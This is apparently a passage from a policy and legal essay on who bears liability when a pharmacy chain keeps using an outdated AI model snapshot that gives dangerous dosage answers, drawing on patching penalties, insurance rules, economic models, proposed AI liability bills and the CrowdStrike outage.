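| Test for 20 days, then switch | €60,000 | €15,000 | €0 | €0 | €75,000 |
| Switch after 60 days | €180,000 | €15,000 | €0 | €0 | €195,000 |
| Filter and switch after 20 days | €12,000 | €15,000 | €10,000 | €0 | €37,000 |
| Filter and switch after 60 days | €36,000 | €15,000 | €10,000 | €0 | €61,000 |

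Testing for 20 days is reasonable because it adds €75,000 of harm and expense but avoids €100,000 of regressions. Waiting another 40 days is much harder to defend because it adds €120,000 of expected harm and the chain learns nothing new. To justify the extra delay, the chain would need another benefit worth more than €3,000 a day.

The filter affects the result more than the speed of the switch does. It saves €2,400 a day, so it pays for itself in just over four days. A chain that adds the filter and takes 60 days to switch causes less total harm and expense than one that switches in 20 days without it, so a judge who looked only at the update date would blame the wrong chain. Over 20 days, the filter and the harm it misses come to €22,000. Sending dosage questions to a pharmacist would therefore be better still if it prevented all the harm and cost less than €1,100 a day.

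By the same calculation, testing without a filter is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 28 days, because by then the harm and the cost of the tests reach €100,000. With the filter, the limit is 125 days. If the old snapshot did €6,000 of harm a day, 20 days of testing without the filter would cost €135,000, so switching at once would be better.

But this comparison depends on how many regressions the tests catch. Xu and Wu found that asking each question once missed more than half of the reliable regressions. If the chain's tests caught only half of the expected €100,000, the 20-day plan would cost €125,000, which is worse than switching at once. The plan with the filter would cost €87,000 and would still be the best.

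No court would have figures this neat. The chain may not know how many customers act on a wrong answer, and people disagree about how to put a price on an injury. Jurors may also dislike the calculation. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies more heavily for having weighed lives against the cost of safety. Even so, a deployer that acted on the result is better off with a record of its reasoning. The arithmetic is most useful for showing which facts a court should ask about.

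### What makes a delay reasonable

A deployer's time to install a fix starts when it knows or should know of the danger. If an emailed notice describes dangerous doses, the time starts the day the email arrives, even if it sits unread in an account that nobody checks.

After that, a delay is easier to defend if the chain had a reason for it, such as testing the new snapshot on its own questions, waiting for a legally required check, or fixing a regression that its tests had found. The chain should also have reduced the danger in the meantime. The power grid's rule is a good model because it allows operators to leave out a patch for good reason, but only if they have a plan. Rosemond, in *Security Patch Management*, written for the grid's regional regulator in Texas, suggests tools that log review and installation dates automatically. With such records, the chain could show what it did each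 week.

Some excuses for delay should count for little. The provider's retirement date is when the old snapshot will stop working, and it doesn't guarantee that the snapshot is safe until then. Being busy is a weak excuse when a filter costs €10,000 and the danger costs €3,000 a day. A chain could point out that most organisations install fixes late, but Judge Hand's court rejected that kind of defence in The T.J. Hooper (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

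The customer must also prove that the delay caused the injury. This is fairly simple for an injury on day 40, because a careful chain would have switched by day 20 and the new snapshot would probably have given the right dose. On day 10, a careful chain would still have been testing the snapshot, but it would already have had a filter, and a filter that stops 80% of dangerous answers would more likely than not have stopped this one. The chain could therefore be liable for an injury during a reasonable testing period if it did nothing to protect customers in that time.

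### Penalties for unpatched systems

The best-known case is Equifax, the American credit reporting company. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building websites, released a fix for a serious flaw. Equifax's security team told staff to install it within 48 hours, but the company did not fix the website where people disputed their credit records. According to a 2018 report by GAO, the congressional watchdog, the order went to an outdated list of recipients and did not reach the people responsible for installing the fix. A later scan also failed to find the flaw. Attackers got in that May and stole data on about 147 million people before Equifax noticed in late July.

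In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal regulators and the states. The Federal Trade Commission stressed in its complaint that Equifax had ordered staff to install a fix but had not checked that they did. A pharmacy chain would be in a similar position if its manager forwarded the provider's warning to a developer, heard nothing back and did not follow up.

US Radiology Specialists had a firewall with a known flaw, but the firewall was too old to take the manufacturer's patch. The company planned to replace it in July 2021 but delayed because of other priorities. Attackers broke in that December, and New York's attorney general secured a $450,000 penalty in 2023. Replacing the firewall was the only complete fix, as replacement is for an AI model that no longer receives updates.

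In March 2025, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined Advanced Computer Software Group £3.07 million over a 2022 attack that disrupted National Health Service systems and exposed the data of 79,404 people. Advanced handled the data for health and care providers. The regulator listed inadequate patching among the company's failings, but the attackers entered through an account without multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. The fine is therefore weaker evidence than the Equifax settlement of how regulators treat late patches.

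All three penalties concern stolen data, where regulators can act without proving what each victim lost. The Houck sisters' case is closer to the pharmacy's because people died and a jury set the damages. Enterprise was liable under ordinary negligence years before the rental law existed, so the lack of a deadline for updating AI models would not protect the pharmacy chain. No reported decision seems to deal with a deployer that declined a model update.

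### What breaking a rule proves in court

In many US states, breaking a safety law without an excuse automatically counts as negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the victim. A rental company that hands over a recalled car and injures the renter would have little room to argue that its delay was reasonable. Some states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence. The usual excuses include having made a reasonable attempt to comply and showing that complying would have been more dangerous than breaking the rule. The second excuse would help a deployer whose mandatory update was itself dangerous.

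The security rules are less useful to an injured customer. CISA's deadlines bind federal agencies, and they bind a contractor only if its contract says so. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the deadlines close to unrealistic and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule everyone must follow. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that insurers, though not bound by the deadlines, may use them as a benchmark. A plaintiff can offer the payment card standard as evidence of what careful businesses do, but breaking a private standard is not usually negligence in itself.

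Courts sometimes let plaintiffs rely on a much broader law. In 2019, the judge handling consumers' claims against Equifax let them argue that the company was negligent because it had broken the federal ban on unfair business practices, which doesn't mention patches. Other courts have rejected the same argument. The consumers' case against Equifax settled before trial.

In Europe, Article 10 of the new product liability directive helps victims more directly. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The pharmacy chain counts as the manufacturer of its assistant, so the customer's claim against it could be much easier to prove if the assistant breaks such a requirement.

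Meeting a deadline does not usually protect a defendant from liability, because American courts treat most safety rules as minimum standards. A business that installs a fix on day 59 of a 60-day limit may still have been careless if a cheap filter would have protected people from day 1. Legislatures can choose to protect businesses that comply. Nevada requires businesses that accept payment cards to follow the card industry's security standard, and those that comply are not liable for damages from a data breach unless gross negligence or deliberate misconduct caused it.

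## How a loss is divided among provider, deployer and insurer

In the pharmacy case, both firms may be at fault, the chain for waiting too long and the provider for sending a vague announcement or leaving out a cheap filter. A court can divide the blame between them, but who ends up paying also depends on the liability rule, the contract between the firms, their insurance, and whether either has gone bankrupt.

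### A loss of $1,000,000

Suppose the overdose costs the customer $1,000,000, and the court puts 40% of the blame on the provider and 60% on the chain. Under joint and several liability, the provider may have to pay the full $1,000,000 and claim $600,000 back from the chain. Under several liability, it owes the customer only its own $400,000 share.

While both firms can pay, the two rules cost them the same, although several liability makes more work for the customer, who has to sue both firms and win against both. The results differ once the chain is insolvent and pays nothing:

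| Rule | State of the chain | Provider pays | Chain pays | Customer's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Solvent | $400,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Several only | Solvent | $400,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several | Insolvent | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Several only | Insolvent | $400,000 | $0 | $600,000 |

The chain's bankruptcy leaves $600,000 unpaid. The provider bears that loss under joint and several liability, and the customer bears it under several liability. If the chain had bought $500,000 of liability insurance, only $100,000 would be left unpaid.

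English law generally makes both firms jointly and severally liable, as the European product liability directive does. American states vary, and many mix the two rules. In Texas, a defendant usually has to cover the others' shares only if its own share is above 50%. At 40%, the provider would owe $400,000 and the customer would bear the rest, but at 51% the provider would owe the full million. In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If the customer's loss were $600,000 in economic losses and $400,000 for pain and suffering, a provider with a 40% share would pay $760,000 and the customer would not recover the other $240,000.

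A provider can protect itself against customers that go bankrupt. It can ask a pharmacy that wants to give health advice for proof of insurance, or charge it more. A person asking the pharmacy's chatbot about cough syrup can do neither. But under joint and several liability, a provider with 5% of the blame could have to pay for the whole loss, and complaints about such results led many American states to limit the rule. The complaint is weaker for a hosted snapshot, because the provider kept answering the dosage questions itself, and much stronger for open weights, whose publisher may not know that the pharmacy exists.

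### What a contract can move

A contract binds only the firms that signed it, so no term between the provider and the chain can reduce what the customer collects. European product liability law also voids any term in a contract with the customer that would do so. The provider and the chain can, however, use a contract to override the court's division of the loss between them.

Business software contracts often cap what one side can claim from the other, commonly at a year's fees. Suppose the chain pays $4,000 a month and neither firm can recover more than $48,000 from the other. The division of the loss then depends more on which firm the customer sues than on how the court divides the blame. If the customer collects the full $1 million from the chain, the chain can recover only $48,000 of the provider's $400,000 share and bears $952,000. If the customer sues the provider instead, the provider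 bears $952,000, although it has only 40% of the blame.

The chain may also have promised to indemnify the provider, meaning to cover its losses, for any claim about the chain's service. If the cap does not apply to that promise, the chain bears the whole million. But a bankrupt chain may be unable to pay, so the provider still has a reason to check its customers' insurance.

Some indemnities protect the deployer instead, and depend on the version in use. A software supplier often promises to defend its customer against claims that the software infringes a patent or copyright, but not if the customer kept an old version when the current one would have avoided the claim. That promise would not cover an overdose, but a provider could apply the same condition to injuries by covering dosage claims only for chains that move to the successor within 30 days of a warning. A chain that was still using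 the old snapshot and injured someone on day 40 would have no cover, though it would have known the deadline in advance. Because the provider would still be selling the old snapshot, such a term would be fair only if the warning described the danger and the successor did not break something else the chain needed.

Providers usually also reserve the right to change or end a snapshot, so they can seldom argue that the contract forced them to keep a dangerous one running. If the chain had negotiated a guaranteed year on the old snapshot, the provider could fairly argue that the chain had bargained for the delay and should bear more of their shared loss.

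### The UK's rule for skipped car updates

The United Kingdom's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* addresses skipped updates. Under the Act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the people it hurt and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a fairly onerous obligation in *The road ahead*, because the insurer pays the whole claim first and may face a long legal fight to get money back. The insurer has two years from the settlement to make its own claim, according to Keoghs' *Driverless Vehicles and Product Liability*. It can pay less if the injured person was partly to blame, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*.

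Section 4 changes this where the accident is a direct result of a failure to install a safety-critical update. The policy may exclude or limit payment for harm to an insured person who knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that the update was safety-critical. The insurer must still pay a harmed person whom the policy does not insure, but it can then recover the money from the insured person who knew about the update, to the extent that the policy provides.

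Suppose that for three weeks a car's owner ignores an instruction not to use self-driving until they install an update. While driving itself, the car brakes too late and hits a cyclist, then a wall. The owner's injuries are valued at £80,000 and the cyclist's at £300,000.

- If the policy contains the exclusion, the insurer can refuse the owner's £80,000.
- The insurer must pay the cyclist £300,000.
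- If the policy allows full recovery, the insurer can then claim that £300,000 from the owner, who ends up bearing £380,000.
- If the policy limits recovery to £20,000, or the owner has only £20,000, the insurer carries the other £280,000 unless it can recover from the manufacturer.

The cyclist gets the full sum regardless of what the policy allows. If the accident had nothing to do with the missing update, the owner is covered too.

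The section can be harsh on insured drivers who do not hold the policy. They lose cover for a forbidden software change only if they actually knew that the policy prohibited it, but the Act makes no such allowance for missed updates. It also refers to "a failure to install" without saying whose failure it must be. A spouse who saw the warning but could not install the update from their own phone might therefore lose cover because the owner did nothing.

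### What counts as safety-critical

Under the Act, an update is safety-critical if the vehicle would be unsafe to use without it. The law firm Mills & Reeve asked what the term meant when the Act was still a Bill, and Keoghs wrote that the provisions raise practical questions.

Whether an update is safety-critical depends on the facts, not the manufacturer's label, so a court may decide only after the crash whether the owner should have stopped driving. The definition also sets no threshold for "unsafe". Suppose the old software causes three crashes per million miles and the new software causes two. If "unsafe" means more dangerous than the latest version, almost every improvement is safety-critical, and owners lose insurance cover for ordinary delay. If it means too dangerous to drive at all, few updates qualify. The narrower reading fits the government's stated aim. According to Pinsent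 Masons, the minister Baroness Sugg wrote that the clause was for the small number of situations in which an insured person has to act.

The rule on skipped updates does not appear to have changed. A 2024 copy of the official revised text has the original wording at the start of section 4 of the 2018 Act, but includes a warning that other changes to the Act were not yet in force. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the government's list of automated cars with an authorisation scheme, which affects which cars the 2018 Act covers. Insurers still have to pay victims first.

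### Would the same pattern suit AI deployers?

The pharmacy's customer would benefit because an insurer would pay at once, and the firms that hold the records would argue later over who ignored which email.

But the car rule relies on compulsory insurance. British drivers must insure against injuring others, while a pharmacy that launches an AI assistant usually does not have to. A law that copied section 4 would have to require insurance, at least for uses that can injure people.

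Letting the insurer recover its full payment from the policyholder would also be bad for a business. A chain buys liability insurance mainly to cover its own carelessness, and slow updating is a common example. If the insurer could always reclaim the money, the chain would be paying for protection it did not have. Limiting recovery to, for example, 20% of the payment would still give the chain a reason to update promptly while keeping the insurance useful.

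Sugg's explanation also assumed that owners would seldom have to act, but a deployer that pins a hosted snapshot always has to act. The definition would also need to change, because it applies to a vehicle as a whole, while a snapshot can be unsafe for dosage questions and safe for telling customers when the shop opens. A better test would be whether it was unsafe to use the old version for the task that caused the harm, with a working filter counted as a substitute for the update. With those changes, I think the pattern is good for hosted models and even better for open weights, where the victim often has no other solvent defendant.

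### Insurance that shrinks with delay

Some cyber insurers already make policyholders carry more of the loss the longer a known flaw stays open. Chubb (2021) offers a Neglected Software Exploit Endorsement, which gives policyholders 45 days to patch a flaw after it appears in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Chubb still provides cover after that, but the policyholder's share of the risk grows at days 46, 90, 180 and 365 if the flaw remains unpatched. Chubb (2022) describes the same steps for Nordic customers. The clause is not standard in every policy, but the company may add it for policyholders with weak patching habits, according to Chubb's *Systemic cyber risk*.

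Suppose the chain's liability insurer used the same steps, counted from the provider's warning, and the chain bore 10% of its loss from day 46, 25% from day 90 and 50% from day 180. These percentages are invented. The chain's share of the damages is $600,000. For the injury on day 40, the insurer would pay all of it, because the grace period had not run out. If the injury had happened on day 60, the chain would pay $60,000, and if it had happened on day 200, the chain would pay $300,000.

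That works well as an incentive while the chain is solvent. If the chain were bankrupt on day 200, the insurer would pay $300,000 and leave $300,000 uncovered. The provider would bear that amount under joint and several liability, but the customer would bear it if liability were several only. The British car rule avoids this gap by making the insurer pay the injured third party first and pursue the policyholder afterwards.

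Other insurers have used a sharper cut-off. Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025) describes policies that deny a claim if the insured left a flaw with a severity score of 8 out of 10 unpatched for 30 days, and reports that they were common among British and Canadian insurers when cover was hard to get. Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer at the competing insurer Coalition, objects that attackers exploit only 1% to 2% of published flaws. Coalition's *Taking responsibility in the age of non-stop CVEs* adds that brokers have resisted the exclusions and that few policies contain them. Coalition gains customers by criticising its rivals' terms, but the objection is sound, because a rule that treats every flaw as urgent makes a business spend its limited time on the 98% that attackers never exploit.

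Insurers can tighten their terms without raising prices. According to HeroDevs' *Cyber insurance and end of life software*, cyber insurance rates fell an average of 3.3% in the last quarter of 2025, while policy wording grew stricter for customers known to run unsupported software. HeroDevs has a commercial interest in such customers, but a deployer that keeps an old model should still check the policy wording as well as the premium.

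None of these time limits would apply to the fault in the pharmacy's model, because the database lists security flaws and a wrong dose is not one. Cyber policies also commonly exclude bodily injury, so the chain would have to rely on its general or professional liability cover. To write a similar clause for model faults, an insurer would need a trusted public list of dangerous snapshots with a date for each entry, and nobody keeps one.

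### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. A party that has to pay for accidents will prevent them when prevention costs less than the accidents would. If the law puts the loss on someone who can prevent it only at great expense, that party either overspends on prevention or lets the accident happen.

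In the pharmacy case, the cheapest avoider depends on how many pharmacies use the snapshot, which only the provider can count. The chain can build a dosage filter for $10,000. Suppose the provider could build one that covers every customer for $50,000 in total. If the chain is the only pharmacy customer, it can avoid the harm more cheaply. If there are 30, building their own filters would cost them $300,000 in total, so the provider should build the filter.

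The law's choice of who bears the loss matters because the parties cannot easily bargain around it. If the 30 chains bore it, they could in theory pay the provider to build the filter, but they don't know each other, and none of them would pay $50,000 to save $10,000. The customers cannot bargain at all.

The party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost can change over time, because the chain can act cheaply only once it knows of the fault. If the chain's own system prompt causes the fault, the chain is nearly always better placed to prevent the loss.

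The main difficulty with this argument is that the best protection often needs both parties. The provider's filter might stop 80% of dangerous answers and a pharmacist most of the rest. If the provider paid for every loss, the chain would have little reason to employ the pharmacist. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Information Security and Externalities*, therefore wants vendors, attackers and network owners to share liability for an attack, and objects to the network owner bearing all of it. In Lam's (2015) formal model of shared liability, a vendor invests the right amount if it pays somewhat less than its customers' full damage and must also meet a well-chosen security standard.

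Charging deployers for late updates also leaves the provider's conduct before release unexamined. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) argues that patching treats symptoms, because companies often deliberately skip secure coding practices to cut costs and reach the market sooner. An AI provider does the equivalent when it releases a model without testing its doses and then relies on customers to install the correction. Even if the deployer could avoid the loss most cheaply on day 40, the provider could have done so before release.

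### Sharing the cost of updating

*Security Patch Management: Share the Burden or Share the Damage?* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) compares two ways of making a software vendor contribute. In its model, a vendor chooses how often to release patches, and a firm that uses the software then chooses how often to install them. Releasing and installing both cost money, and damage grows while flaws stay open. The combined cost is lowest when the firm updates each time the vendor releases patches, but a firm that considers only its own costs may update less often.

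If the vendor pays part of the firm's updating costs, the vendor's release schedule and the firm's update schedule can match and their combined cost can be minimized. Paying part of the firm's damage instead can achieve this only if the schedules already matched.

A simpler calculation without the release schedule shows the main reason. Suppose each update costs a deployer $20,000 to test and install, and the expected damage per day rises by $100 for every day since the last update. If the deployer updates every T days, it spends $20,000/T a day on updates, and the expected damage averages $100 × T/2 a day. The total is lowest when T = √(2 × 20,000/100), which is 20 days.

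Suppose the deployer bears only a quarter of the damage because injured customers bear the rest. It will use $25 instead of $100 in its calculation and update every 40 days. If the provider reimburses half of the deployer's damage, the interval grows to about 57 days because the deployer loses less by waiting. If the provider instead pays three quarters of the cost of each update, the interval falls to 20 days, which is best for all parties combined.

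This is an argument against compensating a deployer for its own losses from delay. It does not apply to compensating the injured customer, as long as the deployer ultimately pays its share. Providers could also reduce delay at little cost by letting deployers use the new model for free while they test it. Google did the opposite when it rerouted requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a successor and charged the newer model's price.

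### When many users share the danger

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) models many users on one network. Users who don't patch endanger the others because attacks can spread from their machines. Patching costs money, so many don't do it. The vendor sets the software's price and, in the long run, decides how much to spend on its security.

They distinguished attacks on flaws that already had a patch from zero-day attacks, which come before the vendor has released one. They then compared three policies:

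- Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for some or all of their losses from zero-day attacks.
- Under patch liability, the vendor pays some or all of users' patching costs.
- Under a security standard, the government requires a minimum level of security during development.

Loss liability performed worst. It did not improve welfare in the short run, when the vendor could not yet change the software's security. August explains in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* that a liable vendor tends to raise prices so that fewer people use the product. Loss liability could help in the long run, but only if zero-day attacks were unlikely. In that case, a security standard could do better, and full patch liability could be the best level of cost sharing. If zero-day attacks were common and patching fairly cheap, partial patch liability did best.

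The flyingpenguin blog post *Who Should be Responsible for Software Security?* calls the argument a tautology, arguing that spending on patches obviously cannot stop attacks that come before a patch. The post draws a comparison with dams, where a better design helps even when repairs come too late. Its main criticism seems mistaken, because August describes the vendor's investment as improving security during design and development. A fairer complaint is that the definition of a zero-day attack, taken from a 2005 news article, covers only attacks that could cripple the world's web infrastructure.

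The findings don't support freeing providers from liability when a deployer updates late. Loss liability in the model covers only harm that occurs before a patch exists, whereas the pharmacy's customer was hurt 40 days after the fix. There are other differences too:

- One pharmacy's old snapshot does not infect another pharmacy, so the danger that drives the model is mostly missing.
- The people who suffer in the model are users who decided whether to buy and patch the software, while the pharmacy's customer decided neither.
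- A patch in the model costs money but never makes the software worse at something, as a new AI model can.
- The vendor cannot fix a user's machine itself, but a hosted provider can filter the snapshot.

The warning about price still applies. A provider that had to pay for every medical injury might refuse to serve pharmacies, including careful ones whose customers would be better off with the assistant. August's suggested discount for customers who agree to patch promptly also suits hosted models, since the provider can see which snapshot each request specifies. August, Dao and Kim have studied the opposite approach, charging customers for control over updates.

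### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed American proposal on this division is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29. It has not become law. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still before the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) as of August 3 was one on intimate images published without consent. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

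The bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system, or caused the harm by intentionally using it contrary to its intended use. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, if the developer was in court and able to pay.

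The bill does not mention skipped updates. Staying on an old snapshot is probably not a substantial modification, because the bill defines that as a deliberate change to the product. Adding a safety filter would not count either, because the definition excludes changes that only reduce a risk. Whether staying on the old snapshot counts as misuse is less clear. If the provider wrote on day 0 that nobody should use the old snapshot for dosage questions, the chain's continued use would go against the provider's stated purpose. A notice that only recommended the successor would not have that effect. Providers would therefore benefit from giving clear warnings, which is one of the bill's better features.

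If the chain counted only as a deployer, the million-dollar loss would fall in one of these ways, assuming the customer proved a claim:

| Situation under the bill | Provider owes | Chain owes |
|---|---|---|
| Chain only kept the old snapshot; provider solvent | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chain only kept the old snapshot; provider insolvent or out of the court's reach | $0 in practice | Up to $1,000,000 |
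| Chain also modified or misused the model; 60% of the harm is due to it | $400,000 | $600,000 |

A deployer held liable in place of an absent developer could seek to recover what it paid from that developer, but a claim against a bankrupt developer is worth little. The rule would matter most to businesses that run open weights from a foreign publisher with no American presence, because they would take on that publisher's liability when they downloaded the model.

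The rule for shared fault makes each firm jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which is hard to distinguish from several liability. If the chain in the last row were bankrupt, the customer might therefore lose $600,000. A customer whose pharmacy had merely kept the old snapshot could collect everything from the provider, so a customer might recover less when the pharmacy behaved worse.

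The chain might not count as only a deployer, though. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system, and the chain may have designed and coded its assistant even though it did not train the model. If so, it would lose the right to dismissal, and its delay could matter under the ordinary claims for careless design or warnings. A chain that bought a finished assistant from a health software company would have a stronger case that it is only a deployer.

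The bill also bans contract terms that "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability, without saying whether a provider's cap at one year's fees would be unreasonable. To win a claim about warnings, a customer must show that the developer knew or should have foreseen the risk when the product left its control. A hosted snapshot arguably never leaves the provider's control, so what the provider knew on day 40 would count. A publisher of open weights would answer only for what it should have known when it released them, so it would not be liable under the bill for failing to give the later warnings that section 10 of the Restatement covers. The bill would let states keep stronger protections, so a customer could probably still use a state's rule on warnings after a sale, and might still sue companies in the chain for negligence under state law.

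A similar bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would make a deployer liable as a developer for a substantial change or an intentional misuse. But the misuse must go against the product's express warranty, so ignoring a later warning might not count.

Other federal proposals would put more responsibility on deployers. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A pharmacy chain that ignored a warning about doses would struggle to argue that the overdose was unforeseeable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley has also proposed making AI firms liable for reckless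 design and users liable for reckless deployment. Leaving a known dosage fault unfiltered for 40 days might well be reckless. But the bill that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced would not cover the pharmacy, because it concerns hacking by AI agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act concentrates on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

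## Forced updates and the right to keep an old version

Rules about who pays for an injury, such as an overdose, do not undo it. The provider of a hosted model could prevent some injuries by moving every customer to the corrected snapshot on the day it is released, with or without their consent. Google came close to this when it sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model. The two best-known disputes over who controls updates, about CrowdStrike's security software and OpenAI's GPT-4o, support opposite conclusions.

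### The argument for forcing safety updates

The argument has four premises, although the last is easy to overlook:

1. A deployer that keeps a dangerous version endangers people who did not choose it.
2. The provider knows more about the danger than the deployer does.
3. Many deployers will not install the fix in time if the choice is theirs.
4. The update will do less harm than the old version would have done.

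If all four hold, the provider should install the update without waiting for consent.

The pharmacy's customers had no say in which version answered them, and neither do a hospital's patients. But a novelist who drafts chapters with an old model endangers nobody, and an adult who confides in an old chatbot mostly risks their own health, which the law usually lets adults do. Danger to other people is a reason to stop the dangerous answers by any method that works, and replacing the model's weights is only one such method.

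The provider usually knows more about the old model's faults, because it sees tests and complaints from all its customers. It knows much less about how the new model will behave inside a particular service. Yu and colleagues found that one update improved a model's grading with one prompt and worsened it with another, and a provider that has never tested the customer's prompt cannot predict which effect an update will have. The provider can also share what it knows, and once it has given the chain a clear warning that includes a failure rate, its better knowledge is a weak reason to overrule the chain.

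There is strong evidence that car owners, security staff and AI developers tend to install fixes late, but few of them seem to have refused. Kim's study of retired models rarely traced problems to deliberate pinning, which suggests that most late deployers would accept an automatic update if they could opt out. Removing the opt-out would add only the deployers who object, and they are the most likely to have a reason to keep the old version.

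### The case for keeping control

An update can be worse than the version it replaces, as ChatGPT's users found in April 2025. A careful deployer may know this before the provider does. If a hospital's tests show that the new version gets doses wrong for kidney patients, forcing the update would injure patients the hospital was protecting. Any injury would then result from the provider's decision rather than the hospital's. A provider that overrules a customer's documented objection has little basis for asking that customer to share the damages.

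Some work also depends on keeping the old version unchanged. Xu and Wu could compare three successive OpenAI models only because all three were still available. A hospital that has tested an assistant on its own patients cannot carry the results over to a replacement. A court trying to determine what the pharmacy's assistant would have told a customer needs the version that customer used, and automatically replacing that version could leave the injured customer without the best evidence.

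Providers may have commercial reasons for retiring a model. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to the number of models served. That is a legitimate reason to retire a model, but not a safety reason. A provider allowed to force only safety updates would be tempted to call every new model a safety update, especially when the new model costs more.

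The last argument is about failures that happen everywhere at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals update at different times and each has a 1% chance of a failure in a given month. About ten will fail in a typical month, and their neighbours can take the patients. If instead all 1,000 receive the same update on the same morning each month, and each update has a 1% chance of being faulty, the average is still ten failures a month. But in most months no hospital fails, and occasionally they all fail together and cannot take each other's patients.

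This is a better argument for staggering updates than for refusing them. Deployers who all stay on one snapshot share its faults too.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that works partly in the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated it. New versions of the program went to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, files that helped Falcon recognise new methods of attack, went out faster, without the staged release or the option to stay behind.

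At 04:09 UTC on Friday, July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update file. A bug in the program that should have rejected the file let it through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but more than 8 million Windows computers had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand.

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million. In October it sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court. In its complaint, Delta Air Lines (2024) says that it had left automatic updates off so that it could control what reached its systems. It also alleges that CrowdStrike:

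- broke a promise in their contract not to introduce an unauthorised "back door";
- did not test the file on even one computer, which would have crashed;
- released it without stages and without a way to undo it.

Both companies' accounts of the settings may be true. The settings Delta chose probably held back new versions of the program, while the faulty file arrived by a different route.

CrowdStrike says it had authorisation and that Georgia law bars Delta's negligence and trespass claims, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. The company also relies on the 2022 contract, which caps liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems and refusal of help. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge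 dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike filed its own suit against Delta that October.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass go ahead. The trespass claim rests on Delta's allegation that the update came "contrary to Delta's election not to receive automatic updates", according to the ruling quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If Delta proves this, an unwanted update could count as unauthorised access to its computers. Transportation Today writes that Ellerbe dismissed the fraud claim, but The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a narrower version about the "back door" survived, which fits better with the passages CRN quotes.

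This ruling, like the one in Garcia, came too early in the case to decide who was right. Ellerbe was also not persuaded by Delta's arguments for avoiding a Georgia rule that generally keeps disputes over a contract within contract law. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to less than $10 million, under 2% of what Delta says it lost.

CrowdStrike reported in its filing for the quarter to April 30, 2026 that the two sides were still exchanging evidence. It also reported that on May 20, 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a class action by airline passengers. The lower court had held that a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims about airline services (CrowdStrike, 2025). The passengers had no say in either company's update settings, and they recovered nothing from the suit. This obstacle applies only to airlines, so it would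 not block a suit by the pharmacy's customer.

Delta's trespass claim would fit an AI model inside a device that the customer owns. It hardly fits a hosted model, because the provider changes only its own computers. The closer parallel for hosted models is that the faulty file reached Delta by a separate route. A deployer that pins a snapshot is in Delta's position if the provider can still change the filter in front of the model without notice.

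### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

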